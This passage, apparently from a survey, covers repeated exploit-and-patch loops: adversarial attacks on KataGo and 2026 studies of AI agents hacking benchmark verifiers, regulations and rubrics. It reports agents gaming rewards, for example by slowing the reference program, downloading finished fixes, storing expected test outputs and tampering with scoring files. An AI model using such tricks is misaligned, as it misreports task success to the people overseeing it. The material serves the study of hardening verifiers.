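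KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such loops. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined how successive networks fared when new adversaries trained against them.

| KataGo network | Training against earlier attacks | New adversary | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
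|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None on cyclic positions | Original cyclic attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Cyclic positions since December 2022 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | The same | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Positions from the two December attacks as well | Cyclic attack with a larger loop | 56% | 65,536 |

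Every patch worked against the attack that prompted it. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without searching ahead. The retrained adversary then won 47% of its games by placing the loop along a side of the board instead of in a corner. The gift attack used a different weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then kept KataGo from recapturing.

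The win rates in the table do not show a trend, because the effort behind each adversary and the amount of search varied. The 47% attack, for example, won only 7 of 40 games when KataGo searched 100,000 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on attacks may narrow the range of attacks that work, but this training did not remove the cyclic weakness from any of the networks they tested, the latest of which dates from May 2024.

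### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu spent well under 1% of training games on these positions, so the loop may have needed more effort. Tseng and colleagues ran a heavier version with nine rounds. In each round they retrained the defender until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then retrained the attacker until it won most games at a set level of search or used up its training budget.

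Each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained to beat, and it generally beat the earlier attackers too. But the ninth attacker, which trained last, still won 42% of its games against the ninth defender at 65,536 visits. This attacker's training took 26% as much computing as the defender's, which includes all of KataGo's earlier training.

Tseng and colleagues could have misread the loop's log as showing progress, because the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own defenders. But the ninth attacker beat those defenders too, and the researchers conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

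The team separately trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. It started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use loops, and it still learned a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games against the ninth defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training didn't help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unpatched KataGo at high levels of search, so the nine rounds did make the defender harder to attack. How much harder depends on the attacker, since the one trained through all nine rounds still won 42% of games at a far higher level of search.

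A comment under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points. On this account, the network learns a simple way of counting a group's free spaces that works in more than 99.9% of positions because loops are so rare, and it sees too few exceptions to learn anything better. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design was responsible by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead, since an opponent with the same blind spot never punishes the mistake.

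### What carries over to simulators

In Go, patches repair a player, whereas the rest of this history is about repairing simulators. Still, KataGo's network does part of a model's job, because it predicts who will win from a position. Those predictions can be checked against the rules of Go, which settle every game exactly. A cyclic attack steers play towards positions that the network misjudges, much as a planner steers towards states that a learned world model gets wrong. Both kinds of network learn their corrections from examples, so a patch may fix the examples and miss close variants. The differences between the nine attackers' loops look slight to a person, but they were enough to turn a win into a loss for each defender.

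The comparison is weaker for simulators that engineers write by hand. The NERO team could stop every robot from climbing every wall by repairing the faulty line of engine code, but KataGo has no line of code that determines how it treats loops. KataGo can also make up for some of its network's mistakes by searching further during a game, while a simulator has no second check on its errors.

In the Go experiments, the adversary also trains against a frozen defender that can't respond. That is the right test for a program that its makers never update after release. If they keep repairing it, the speed of each side matters more, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while the attacker is still learning. Speed was a problem in their own loop, where finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

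### How an opponent creates new exploits

In the six-plan example, the list of overrated plans is fixed before the loop begins, and each patch removes one. An opponent that adapts can make one flaw more useful by defending against another, even though the code has no new bugs. The rule that made box surfing possible was in the hide-and-seek code from the first game, but seekers had little reason to use it while they could put a ramp against the shelter. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, surfing became the best way in. The same could happen in hockey if a goalie that learns to cover backhand shots from the right leaves more room on the left.

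Some contests can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to paper. If the player switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and so on. Even with only three moves, this loop never ends as long as each side answers only the other's latest move. It ends if the player prepares for all three moves at once by choosing each at random a third of the time, because then no opponent can gain an advantage.

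The Go results don't look like such a circle. The defenders retained what they had learned because their training data still included games from every previous round, and each new attacker could usually beat the older defenders too. Both sides kept improving, and the attackers kept finding loops of a new shape. A comment on the post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compares this sort of retraining to "squeezing a balloon", because the weak spot moves elsewhere.

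Patching a Go program could end in principle, because Go is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, so a best strategy exists that no adversary could exploit. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. They did not test this, and their nine rounds produced only variations on the loop. The gift attack came from a separate search, which they started from an early adversary to encourage exploration.

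## Measured patch loops in AI training and test environments

Among the robot and game cases, only the Go experiments measured an attacker's success after successive repairs. The other histories mostly show which exploit followed which repair. In 2026 four research groups recorded this loop of exploit and repair in the environments where developers train and test AI agents. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files or browse the web. The environment gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program called a verifier decides whether it earns the reward, for example by running tests or timing the result.

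In this version of the loop, the verifier is the model, and the reference it approximates is a careful judgement of whether the agent did what the task's author wanted. An exploit is a submission that earns the reward without doing the task, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker succeeds at this. Agents have more opportunities for exploits than evolved creatures did, because they often work on the same machine as the code that scores them.

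To find out how common the problem is, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three recent language models the descriptions of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks (collections of test tasks) and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not see the verifiers' code. After another language model set aside the runs that solved the task honestly, the three models had succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of the 323 had several separate weaknesses. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents got past its verifier in three unrelated ways, so patching any one would have left the other two.

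### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues then built a loop in which three agents take turns. The hacker gets up to three attempts per round to earn the reward without doing the task, and after a failed attempt it receives a summary of what went wrong. When an attempt succeeds, the fixer studies it and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. The solver then tries to do the task honestly under the edited verifier, because a fixer could stop every attack by making the verifier reject everything. The edit takes effect only if the solver passes. Otherwise the program discards it, and the fixer tries again with a record of the solver's failure.

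The loop ends for a task when all three of the attacker's attempts in a round fail. The researchers then call the task "robust against the current hacker". The loop also ends if the fixer decides three times in a row that the supposed exploit was an honest solution, or after ten rounds of attack.

The attacker can read the verifier's code, which agents in ordinary training and testing can't do. Fixers working on different tasks share their patches, since tasks in one benchmark often use the same scoring code. The attacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the team tested the patched verifiers with the stronger models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

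### Fourteen iterations on KernelBench

In KernelBench, agents write GPU programs that must compute the same result as a reference program in less time, and the score is the speedup. Its 100 basic tasks share one verifier, so the team measured attacks on a single task, multiplying square matrices. They collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try each one about nine times, which produced 133 "hinted" attacks. The model also produced 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. The team ran this fixed set of submissions against successive versions of the verifier. An attack counted as a success if the verifier reported at least a twelvefold speedup.

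| Version of the verifier | Hinted attacks accepted, as the loop left it | Honest solutions accepted, as the loop left it | Hinted attacks accepted, two checks relaxed | Unhinted attacks accepted, two checks relaxed | Honest solutions accepted, two checks relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 61% | 98% |
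| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

To save time on KernelBench, the team used the benchmark's own reference solution as the solver. That solution never calls the standard function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions show agents how to use it. The fixer's patches blocked the function along with the exploits, and because the reference solution still passed, the loop kept patches that rejected every honest solution in the test set. After the loop, the team showed the fixer one rejected solution, and it loosened the two checks responsible. The team then made the same change to earlier versions.

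The jump from 17% to 41% at iteration 5 came from relaxing the verifier. Before that change, the iteration 5 version blocked nearly all attacks and all honest work. Relaxing it let the honest solutions back in, along with many of the attacks. The attacker had not become stronger, since the 133 submissions were the same throughout. By iteration 8 the verifier had other defences, and the same change let no attacks through.

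A patch can also undo an earlier correction. At iteration 11 the fixer tested the verifier with its own honest solution, saw the solution fail, and narrowed the check. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, which tended to set up the GPU differently. In the next two iterations the fixer imported shared patches from tasks where no fixer had made this correction, and acceptance fell back to zero. In the six-plan example no patch could do this, because each one changed a single value and left it correct.

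The test attacks, which used publicly known exploits, all failed from iteration 8 onwards, but the loop's own attacker was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 iterations, or about 24 hours. On another task, the loop's attacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862. Attackers that could not see the verifier's code never tried this in 49 attempts on the same task.

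The team also ran weaker versions of the loop, in which the attacker could not read the verifier, the fixers did not share patches, or both. All of these stopped because the attacker failed.

| Attacker reads the verifier | Fixers share patches | When the attacker gave up | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, hinted / unhinted | Claude Opus 4.7's success, hinted / unhinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | – | – | 62% / 76% | 44% / 61% |
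| No | No | Iteration 2 | 52% / 20% | 44% / 61% |
| No | Yes | Iteration 5 | 6% / 0% | 2% / 6% |
| Yes | No | Iteration 8 | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Still finding exploits after 14 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The earlier a loop stopped, the weaker its final verifier. The loop that stopped at iteration 2 made no measurable difference against Opus. The rule of stopping after three failed attempts helps explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 20% of its unhinted attacks on that verifier, and an attacker with that success rate fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Each row covers one run on one task, so the exact stopping points could easily have been different.

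The zeros are also limited evidence, because Gemini and Opus wrote their attacks without any feedback from the patched verifiers. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is the right test, because agents in deployment don't see the verifier either. But an agent in training learns from the reward, and in Go, adversaries that retrained against a patched network often beat it again.

### The cost to honest solvers

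Terminal Bench tasks are more varied command-line jobs, and their tests differ from task to task. Here the loop ran on 77 tasks, with a language model as its solver. Unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 39% of attempts before the loop and 17% afterwards. Hinted attacks, based on eight strategies that people had proposed, fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%.

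Some of the fall in attacks may therefore come from the patches making the checks stricter overall. Relative to their starting levels, accepted honest solutions fell by 14%, successful hinted attacks by 22% and successful unhinted attacks by 57%. Only unhinted attacks fell enough more than honest solutions to show that the patches mostly separated exploits from honest work.

A patched verifier that accepts one solver's solution may still reject other valid ones. In one task, agents had to debug a program that fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared the program's internal calculations with a reference, which blocked agents that faked the signs of success. The test also rejected honest agents that had added regularization, a common and legitimate change to the formula.

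The team compared the full loop on Terminal Bench with versions that each lacked one feature. The starting figures below are averages of three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Loop | Hinted attacks accepted | Unhinted attacks accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 52% | 42% | 79% |
| Shared patches only | 56% | 22% | 77% |
| Attacker reads the verifier, no sharing | 46% | 24% | 73% |
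| Both | 40% | 17% | 65% |

The loop that blocked the most attacks also rejected the most honest work. The loop with only shared patches barely affected honest solvers and halved unhinted attacks, but hinted attacks rose. The rise is clearer, from 43% to 51%, when a language-model judge removes attack attempts that were really honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that no patch covered the eight strategies because this loop's attacker never tried anything like them, and that the patches added scoring code those strategies could hijack.

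After the full loop, 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight strategies, down from 100%. Some tasks cannot be patched within their setup. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The task runs in a container, an isolated workspace without access to the underlying disk, where a file deleted this way leaves the same traces as one deleted normally. The reference distinguishes the two results, but no verifier inside the container can, so someone would have to rebuild the environment.

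### Attacking again after the patch

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that attacks whole benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's source code, map how scoring works, check for eight types of flaw and write a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during an official run. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reached near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

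Exploits are much easier to find with access to a benchmark's code. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents only the task descriptions, the agents found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which had the benchmark's code, found an exploit that worked on almost all the tasks in a set of the same size. It looked for flaws in the infrastructure the tasks share, where a single flaw can make every task exploitable.

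Another agent then patched each benchmark, which cut the old exploits' success rates to near zero on almost all of them. But when the researchers reran BenchJack to look for new exploits, they found that only four of the ten patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and that SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench were still highly exploitable.

Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the benchmarks' design. When the agent and the scoring code share a process or workspace, a patch can block one way of tampering, but the agent can still reach the scorer. They call such flaws "design choices to be undone". The benchmarks that held up better kept the agent separate from the scoring code, scored by fixed rules and read the agent's output in a strict format.

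The patch loop continued on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. It would stop if BenchJack could not produce a working exploit or if the remaining flaws needed a redesign. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round, and within three rounds it was below 10% on all four benchmarks and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The researchers chose these benchmarks because the first patch had already worked well on them, so the result is little evidence about the other six. Good design doesn't fully explain the choice, since their own audit had listed poor isolation among SWE-bench Pro's major flaws. BenchJack was both the attacker in the loop and the tool that measured the outcome, so a zero means that BenchJack found no exploits. The figures for the patching rounds are all hack rates. Wang and colleagues describe no solver, and the KernelBench loop showed that a verifier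 that rejects everything can also have a hack rate of zero.

### A hundred iterations of patched regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that regulations have the same structure as verifiers, because both set measurable conditions and leave part of their purpose unwritten. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings, each with a written regulation, a role to play and a scoring rule. In 32 of them, the regulation is real, on subjects such as drug patents or airline tickets, but the researchers removed amendments that closed loopholes and checked whether a planner would rediscover those loopholes. The other 40 settings have planted loopholes, and half of these settings are invented worlds.

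The planner, a language model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a plan in ordinary prose. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from a written description of the setting and calculates the score. The planner receives the regulation, the scoring rule and all patches so far, but not the list of actions or the description of their effects.

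After each iteration, Gemini adds a written rule to the regulation for every successful exploit. A plan that breaks one of these rules gets no reward. The other plans get more reward the higher they rank among that iteration's six plans, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then adjusts the planner's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward plans more likely.

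Liu and colleagues compared this with three searches that kept the weights fixed, each also limited to 60 plans per setting. On the real regulations, the trained planner rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. A fixed-weight planner that was shown its own growing list of patches found 43%. Sampling 60 plans at once without patches found 54%, and an evolutionary search that combined and altered plans found 53%. The fixed-weight planner thus did worse with patches than with no feedback, and Liu and colleagues say its plans stayed close to what it would have written at the start.

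Training lost its advantage on the planted loopholes. In the invented worlds it found 52%, against 61% for the 60 plans at once, and in the other planted settings it tied the evolutionary search at 52%. The researchers think this is because each of these settings concentrates its exploits around one planted loophole, so little remains once a search has found it. A benchmark with planted flaws may therefore make a patch loop look closer to ending than it would be on real rules.

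The team extended training from 10 to 100 iterations on five of the real regulations. The planner found between 12 distinct loopholes (in the salary cap of the NBA, the American basketball league) and 65 (in airline ticketing), and it was still finding them late in the runs. The best scores, however, came at the very start for airline tickets and credit cards, at iteration 12 for drug patents, at iteration 36 for the salary cap, and at iteration 50 for government procurement. Later plans often scored low and used much the same trick, reworded to fit the new rules.

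The loophole count therefore includes both new tricks and rewordings of old ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which ban the visible form of an exploit but leave its mechanism intact. The scoring rule stays the same, so it still rewards that mechanism. In a separate test, raising the scoring rule's penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many known loopholes the planner found.

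They conclude that patching and exploitation keep driving each other indefinitely. The data fit this, but 100 iterations can't show that the cycle would never end. In the last iteration, no plan passed in four of the five settings, presumably because each broke one of the accumulated rules. In the fifth, airline ticketing, one plan in six (17%) passed. These low pass rates could mean that the loopholes were running out or that the rules had become hard for any plan to satisfy. The study can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure whether an honest plan would still pass.

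Liu and colleagues also warn that the simulator and its short list of actions simplify how institutions work, and that they tested no closed frontier models. Known amendments cover only the loopholes that regulators noticed. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the settings, wrote the patches and judged which loopholes matched, so its mistakes could affect every part of the loop. Human checks were fairly reassuring, since Gemini's judgments matched human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of loophole and amendment, and annotators accepted about 90% of the sampled readings of a plan's actions.

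### 305 fixes during one training run

The company General Reasoning ran the patch loop while training a general-purpose language model, with no separate attacker. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 120 billion parameters and learned to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments. The company audited the environments before training and then every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. It looked for signs of exploits, such as access to scoring files or many sessions with exactly the same score. It also reconstructed the work behind the three best results in each environment.

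Over the run, 305 fixes were merged across 114 environment repositories, covering crashes, wrong answer keys and broken tasks as well as exploits. Leaks were the most common exploit, and 60 environments showed agents some form of the answer, often in feedback or error messages. In 16 environments, giving the same answer every time earned much of the score. In one graphics task, compilation was supposed to fail in 93% of the visible compile tests. The three best scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.37 for the best honest program, and about 80% of each came from making compilation fail every time.

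When the team closed one route, agents often found another. Some coding tasks came with the project's full history, where agents could look up the finished repair. After the team removed that history, agents in one environment downloaded the repair from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking the network entirely would have broken tasks that need to download software, so the team wrote rules to allow or block particular sites and pages.

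The same thing happened with a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agents could see the environment's test programs, so the team graded submissions on copies with different names and spacing to catch any that had stored the expected outputs. One agent stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6% of the time, and Zarov and colleagues say that generating new test programs for every submission would solve the problem completely.

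The team generally advises fixing the property that the task requires. For tasks that ask for a program written from scratch, they first relied on isolating the running program to stop it from calling existing software. The isolation had been failing silently from the start, and even working isolation can't detect a library copied into the code. They now check the source code and the build before the program runs. They also run the checks that matter outside the agents' workspace, because the agents can replace almost any file there, including the checking tools.

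These defences sometimes blocked honest work. The team made fixes in 23 environments where checks had stopped honest submissions or the scoring had hidden their results. They now treat warnings raised while a program runs as information only, and measure again before blocking a submission. They also rejected a rule that would have refused to grade any submission whose isolation failed, because an agent could then break the isolation to get an error instead of a bad grade.

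Zarov and colleagues give no success rate for each round, so we can't tell from their record whether exploits became rarer. The model was also changing throughout, so an exploit that one audit missed might have been beyond the model's ability at the time. They report that the model's sessions revealed many types of exploit before code review did.

### Which loops ended

| Loop | Attacker | What the patches changed | State at the end |
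|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, weakest version | Fixed language model, verifier hidden | Verifier | Attacker failed at iteration 2, stronger models still succeeded |
| KernelBench, full version | Fixed language model, verifier visible | Verifier | New exploits still appearing, known ones blocked |
| WebArena and OSWorld | Coding agent that reads the benchmark | Benchmark code | BenchJack found no exploit within three rounds |
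| SocioHack, long runs | Language model that learns between iterations | Written rules only | New loopholes still appearing late in the runs |
| Avalon-M1 | The model in training | Scoring, workspace and network access | Fixes continued during the run |

The weakest KernelBench loop ended because its attacker was weak, so it is a poor guide to what ends a loop permanently. WebArena and OSWorld are better guides because their attacker could read the code and searched afresh after each patch. According to Wang and colleagues, the design of these benchmarks also gave the agent less opportunity to interfere with its own score. A patch on such a benchmark can remove a leaked answer or a loose comparison without leaving the scorer exposed to the agent by another route. Results from Terminal Bench support the same explanation. It remained exploitable after a patch in Wang and colleagues' test, and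 at least one known strategy still worked on nearly all the tasks that Zhong and colleagues hardened.

The success of a patch also seems to depend on what it changes. SocioHack's patches only added rules and did not change the scoring, and the exploits changed to fit the new wording. Zarov and colleagues' early fixes had the same weakness, and when exploits reappeared by other routes, the team switched to checking for the required property. Some properties can't be checked this way, however. No check inside the container can recognize the securely deleted file, and the purpose of a regulation may not be written down in a form that a simulator could test.

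In the two loops where the attacker learned from reward, it was also still finding exploits. BenchJack and the KernelBench attacker kept the same weights throughout, but the loops differ in too many other ways to show whether learning keeps a loop going. The KernelBench attacker kept finding exploits without learning, and no group ran a learning and a fixed attacker against the same patched verifier. The closest controlled comparison is between the KernelBench versions, which differ only in what the attacker could read and whether the fixers shared patches. Every KernelBench loop that ended by itself left a verifier that at least one known strategy could still beat, while the loop that never ended left one that no known strategy could beat.

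## How much one patch removes

How long a patching loop runs depends partly on how many exploits each patch removes besides the one that prompted it. A patch can correct a single plan, correct a region around that plan, remove the mechanism behind the exploit, redesign the system, or forbid part of the plan space.

Correcting one plan takes one trial in the reference. If the model stores a separate value for every plan, as in the six-plan example, the correction adds no new error. But where plans vary continuously, it removes almost nothing, because the planner can shift a joint angle by a thousandth of a degree and get a new plan that the model still overrates. A patch may not remove even one exploit, since some loopholes need several independent rules to close them. Liu and colleagues call the smallest number of rules needed the loophole's depth.

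Patching a learned model usually changes its predictions over a whole region of states, because the same weights produce all of them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses this deliberately. It corrects the trajectories the planner produces and retrains the model on them, which widens the range of states the model predicts reliably. This requires new data and more training.

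*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports the effect of such a patch. The world model LeWM predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp had missed. The researchers ran the trained planner, collected its attempts, including the failures, and retrained both the model and the planner on them. On hard problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another world model, PLDM. They ran two rounds and kept the one that did better on validation problems, which was the first for LeWM and the second for PLDM. They did not determine when the exploitation comes back. Retraining can also do harm, as it did in 13 of Singh's 18 simulators.

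Fixing the underlying cause can close many exploits at once, but someone has to find it first. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing the reward, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which they fix by changing the environment. On the Wall task, the cause was wrong position labels. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels solved 82% of the problems, while the original solved 39%. Where tasks share scoring code, as in Zhong and colleagues' pool of shared defences, one repair can also protect other tasks. But a repair may break something else, as the speed cap in PhysX did.

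A redesign changes which exploits are possible. Ofria's final filter did this for his replicating programs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by moving the grading out of the agent's workspace before the patch loop starts. An attack can then work only through the outputs the agent hands over or the way the verifier checks them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the method cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. That drop includes the effects of both the separation and the patches that followed.

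Large overhauls take a lot of engineering time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then found an exploit in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. A redesign can also block honest work, for example by removing network access that a task needs.

Forbidding a region takes less work than correcting the model there, but it also rules out good plans. Tian and colleagues limited planned actions to the range in the training data. On TwoRoom, another task of moving between rooms, the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost fell from 7% to 1%, but overall success fell from 77% to 70%.

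### Counting the patches

A simple count gives a limit on how many patches a loop can need. If d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each plan, every plan is a point in a d-dimensional unit cube. Dividing the cube into cells of side 0.1 gives ten cells along each axis and 10^d in total. If each patch permanently fixes one cell, the loop needs at most 10^d patches, which is 100 for d = 2, a million for d = 6 and 10^20 for d = 20. At a million patches a second, 10^20 patches would take about three million years.

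One patch can fix a whole cell only if the model's errors are smooth. Let e(x) be the model's value for plan x minus the plan's value in the reference, and suppose e changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the search finds an exploit x₀, the patch subtracts e(x₀) from the modelled value of every plan in the same cell. The cell's diagonal is 0.1√d, so every plan in the cell is within that distance of x₀ and has a remaining error of at most 0.1L√d. If the team tolerates errors of that size, it never has to patch the cell again.

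This tolerance grows with d. Keeping it at its two-dimensional level of about 0.14L requires smaller cells, which raises the number of cells to about 34 million for d = 6 and 10^30 for d = 20.

Smoothness often fails where objects touch. A gripper that closes a millimetre too far to one side misses the cube, so one cell can contain both exploits and good plans. A correction that suits the exploits then makes the model underrate the good plans. The plan space must also be bounded, because plans of unlimited length would need an unlimited number of cells. Patches must not undo earlier ones either. In the KernelBench loop, fixers imported shared patches that undid a correction, and if that can keep happening, counting cells does not limit the number of patches.

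Even when all three assumptions hold, 10^d is an upper limit on the number of patches needed. Many cells may contain no serious error, and the planner never visits cells that score poorly in the model. The number comes close to 10^d only in bad cases, such as when every cell has a separate error that makes plans exploiting it look better than the best plan that exploits no error.

### Adding the worst case each round

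Engineers face a similar loop in robust optimization, where they want a design that works for every possible value of some uncertain quantity. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, give an example with 40 antennas, each of which may be slightly out of position. The task is to choose a weight for each antenna's signal so that the array picks up as little as possible from unwanted directions.

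The method starts with a list of scenarios that contains only the intended positions. Each round finds the best design for the scenarios on the list, searches all allowed positions for those that make this design fail worst, and adds them to the list. The loop stops when the worst failure is no larger than a tolerance V. The list corresponds to the model, the full set of allowed positions to the reference, and each new scenario to a patch.

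Unlike most patches in the earlier cases, a new scenario rules out the design that failed and others that fail in the same way, without ruling out any design that works in every scenario or removing the earlier scenarios.

This makes it possible to prove that the loop ends. Let G be the most that any constraint can change per unit of distance between designs. Suppose a design broke some constraint by more than V. Every later design must satisfy that constraint, so it lies more than V/G away. Balls of radius V/(2G) around the successive designs therefore don't overlap. If all the candidate designs fit in a ball of radius R, these smaller balls all fit in a ball of radius R + V/(2G). With n unknowns in the design, comparing volumes gives at most

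(2RG/V + 1)^n

rounds without success. Mutapcic and Boyd print (RG/V + 1)^n, because their proof treats V/G as the diameter of the balls in one step and as their radius in the next. With R = G = 1 and V = 0.1, the corrected limit is 441 rounds for two unknowns and about 3 × 10^26 for twenty, so it grows as fast as the cell count.

The antenna problem has 80 unknowns, two for each complex weight. With R = G = 1, the limit at the tolerance Mutapcic and Boyd used would exceed 10^300 rounds, but in practice the method took 20 and had a very good design after 10. They report that about ten rounds are typical.

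One reason is that a round can add many patches. The antenna problem has 322 constraints, one for each unwanted direction and one for the wanted direction, and each round adds a scenario for every constraint that the design breaks. Another reason is that only a few scenarios determine the final design. In a linear problem with n unknowns, for example, n constraints are enough to determine the best solution.

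The robust design also performed worse when the antennas were exactly in place. Its gain in the worst unwanted direction was 0.205, about 80 times the original design's 0.0026. But the worst position errors raised the robust design's gain only to 0.212, whereas the original design was extremely sensitive to such errors.

The proof assumes that each search finds the true worst case. A search that misses it underestimates how badly a design can fail, so the loop may stop too soon. Mutapcic and Boyd therefore suggest searching hardest when checking whether to stop. The proof doesn't require the problem to be convex (roughly, free of misleading local optima), but without convexity, finding the best design in each round may be too hard.

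### Why plans use fewer dimensions

Robot plans also have fewer effective dimensions than their length suggests. The plans that Tian and colleagues studied have 25 actions, but the world models predict only one new state for every block of five. On TwoRoom, a small network given only the states before and after a block could recover the sum of the block's actions almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average. Many different blocks therefore lead to the same predicted state. If each action has two numbers, a plan contains 50 numbers, but only the ten in its five sums affect the prediction. The number of cells falls from 10^50 to 10^10.

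Tian and colleagues' patch, the round-trip check, uses a small network to infer the sum of the actions in each block from the predicted states. The check penalizes the plan when that sum differs from the planned one. Comparing individual actions would also have penalized good plans, because the states don't determine those actions. The check left the world model unchanged and added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Wall it raised the success rate from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% reached by correcting the labels. One change to the scoring rule thus steered the planner away from many exploits without anyone finding each one.

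Using fewer dimensions helps, but ten billion cells are still too many to patch one at a time, and the number grows with longer plans or a robot with more joints. The planner can also choose plans unlike those in the training data. Clipping the actions didn't help on Cube because the planner could still combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Written answers are even harder to patch because no short list of numbers describes every way to phrase one.

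### Repairing rubrics under attack

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often train language models with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, measured how much repairing a rubric helps. A language model that can read the rubric writes an exploit, which here means an answer that earns a high score but gives the reader as little help as it can. For comparison, the model also answers the task honestly, with the rubric hidden from it. The exploit's lead is its score minus the honest answer's score.

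A repair adds criteria to the rubric. The program accepts a new positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a new penalty only if the exploit triggers it and the honest answer doesn't. On one task about collarbone injuries, the exploit scored 1.00 and the better answer 0.47. The original rubric gave credit for mentioning that a missed backward displacement matters. The new criterion required stating that about 30% of such dislocations press on structures in the chest. It cut the exploit's lead by 0.32, not enough on its own to put the better answer ahead.

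While training a model with nine billion parameters, the loop processed 540 exploit cases on 287 tasks and accepted 1,451 new criteria, or about 2.7 per case. The average exploit had a lead of 0.40 when the loop caught it, and each criterion reduced the lead by 0.23 on average, so two or three criteria should usually be enough to eliminate the lead of the exploit they were written for. But when the attacker tried again after the first repair, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%).

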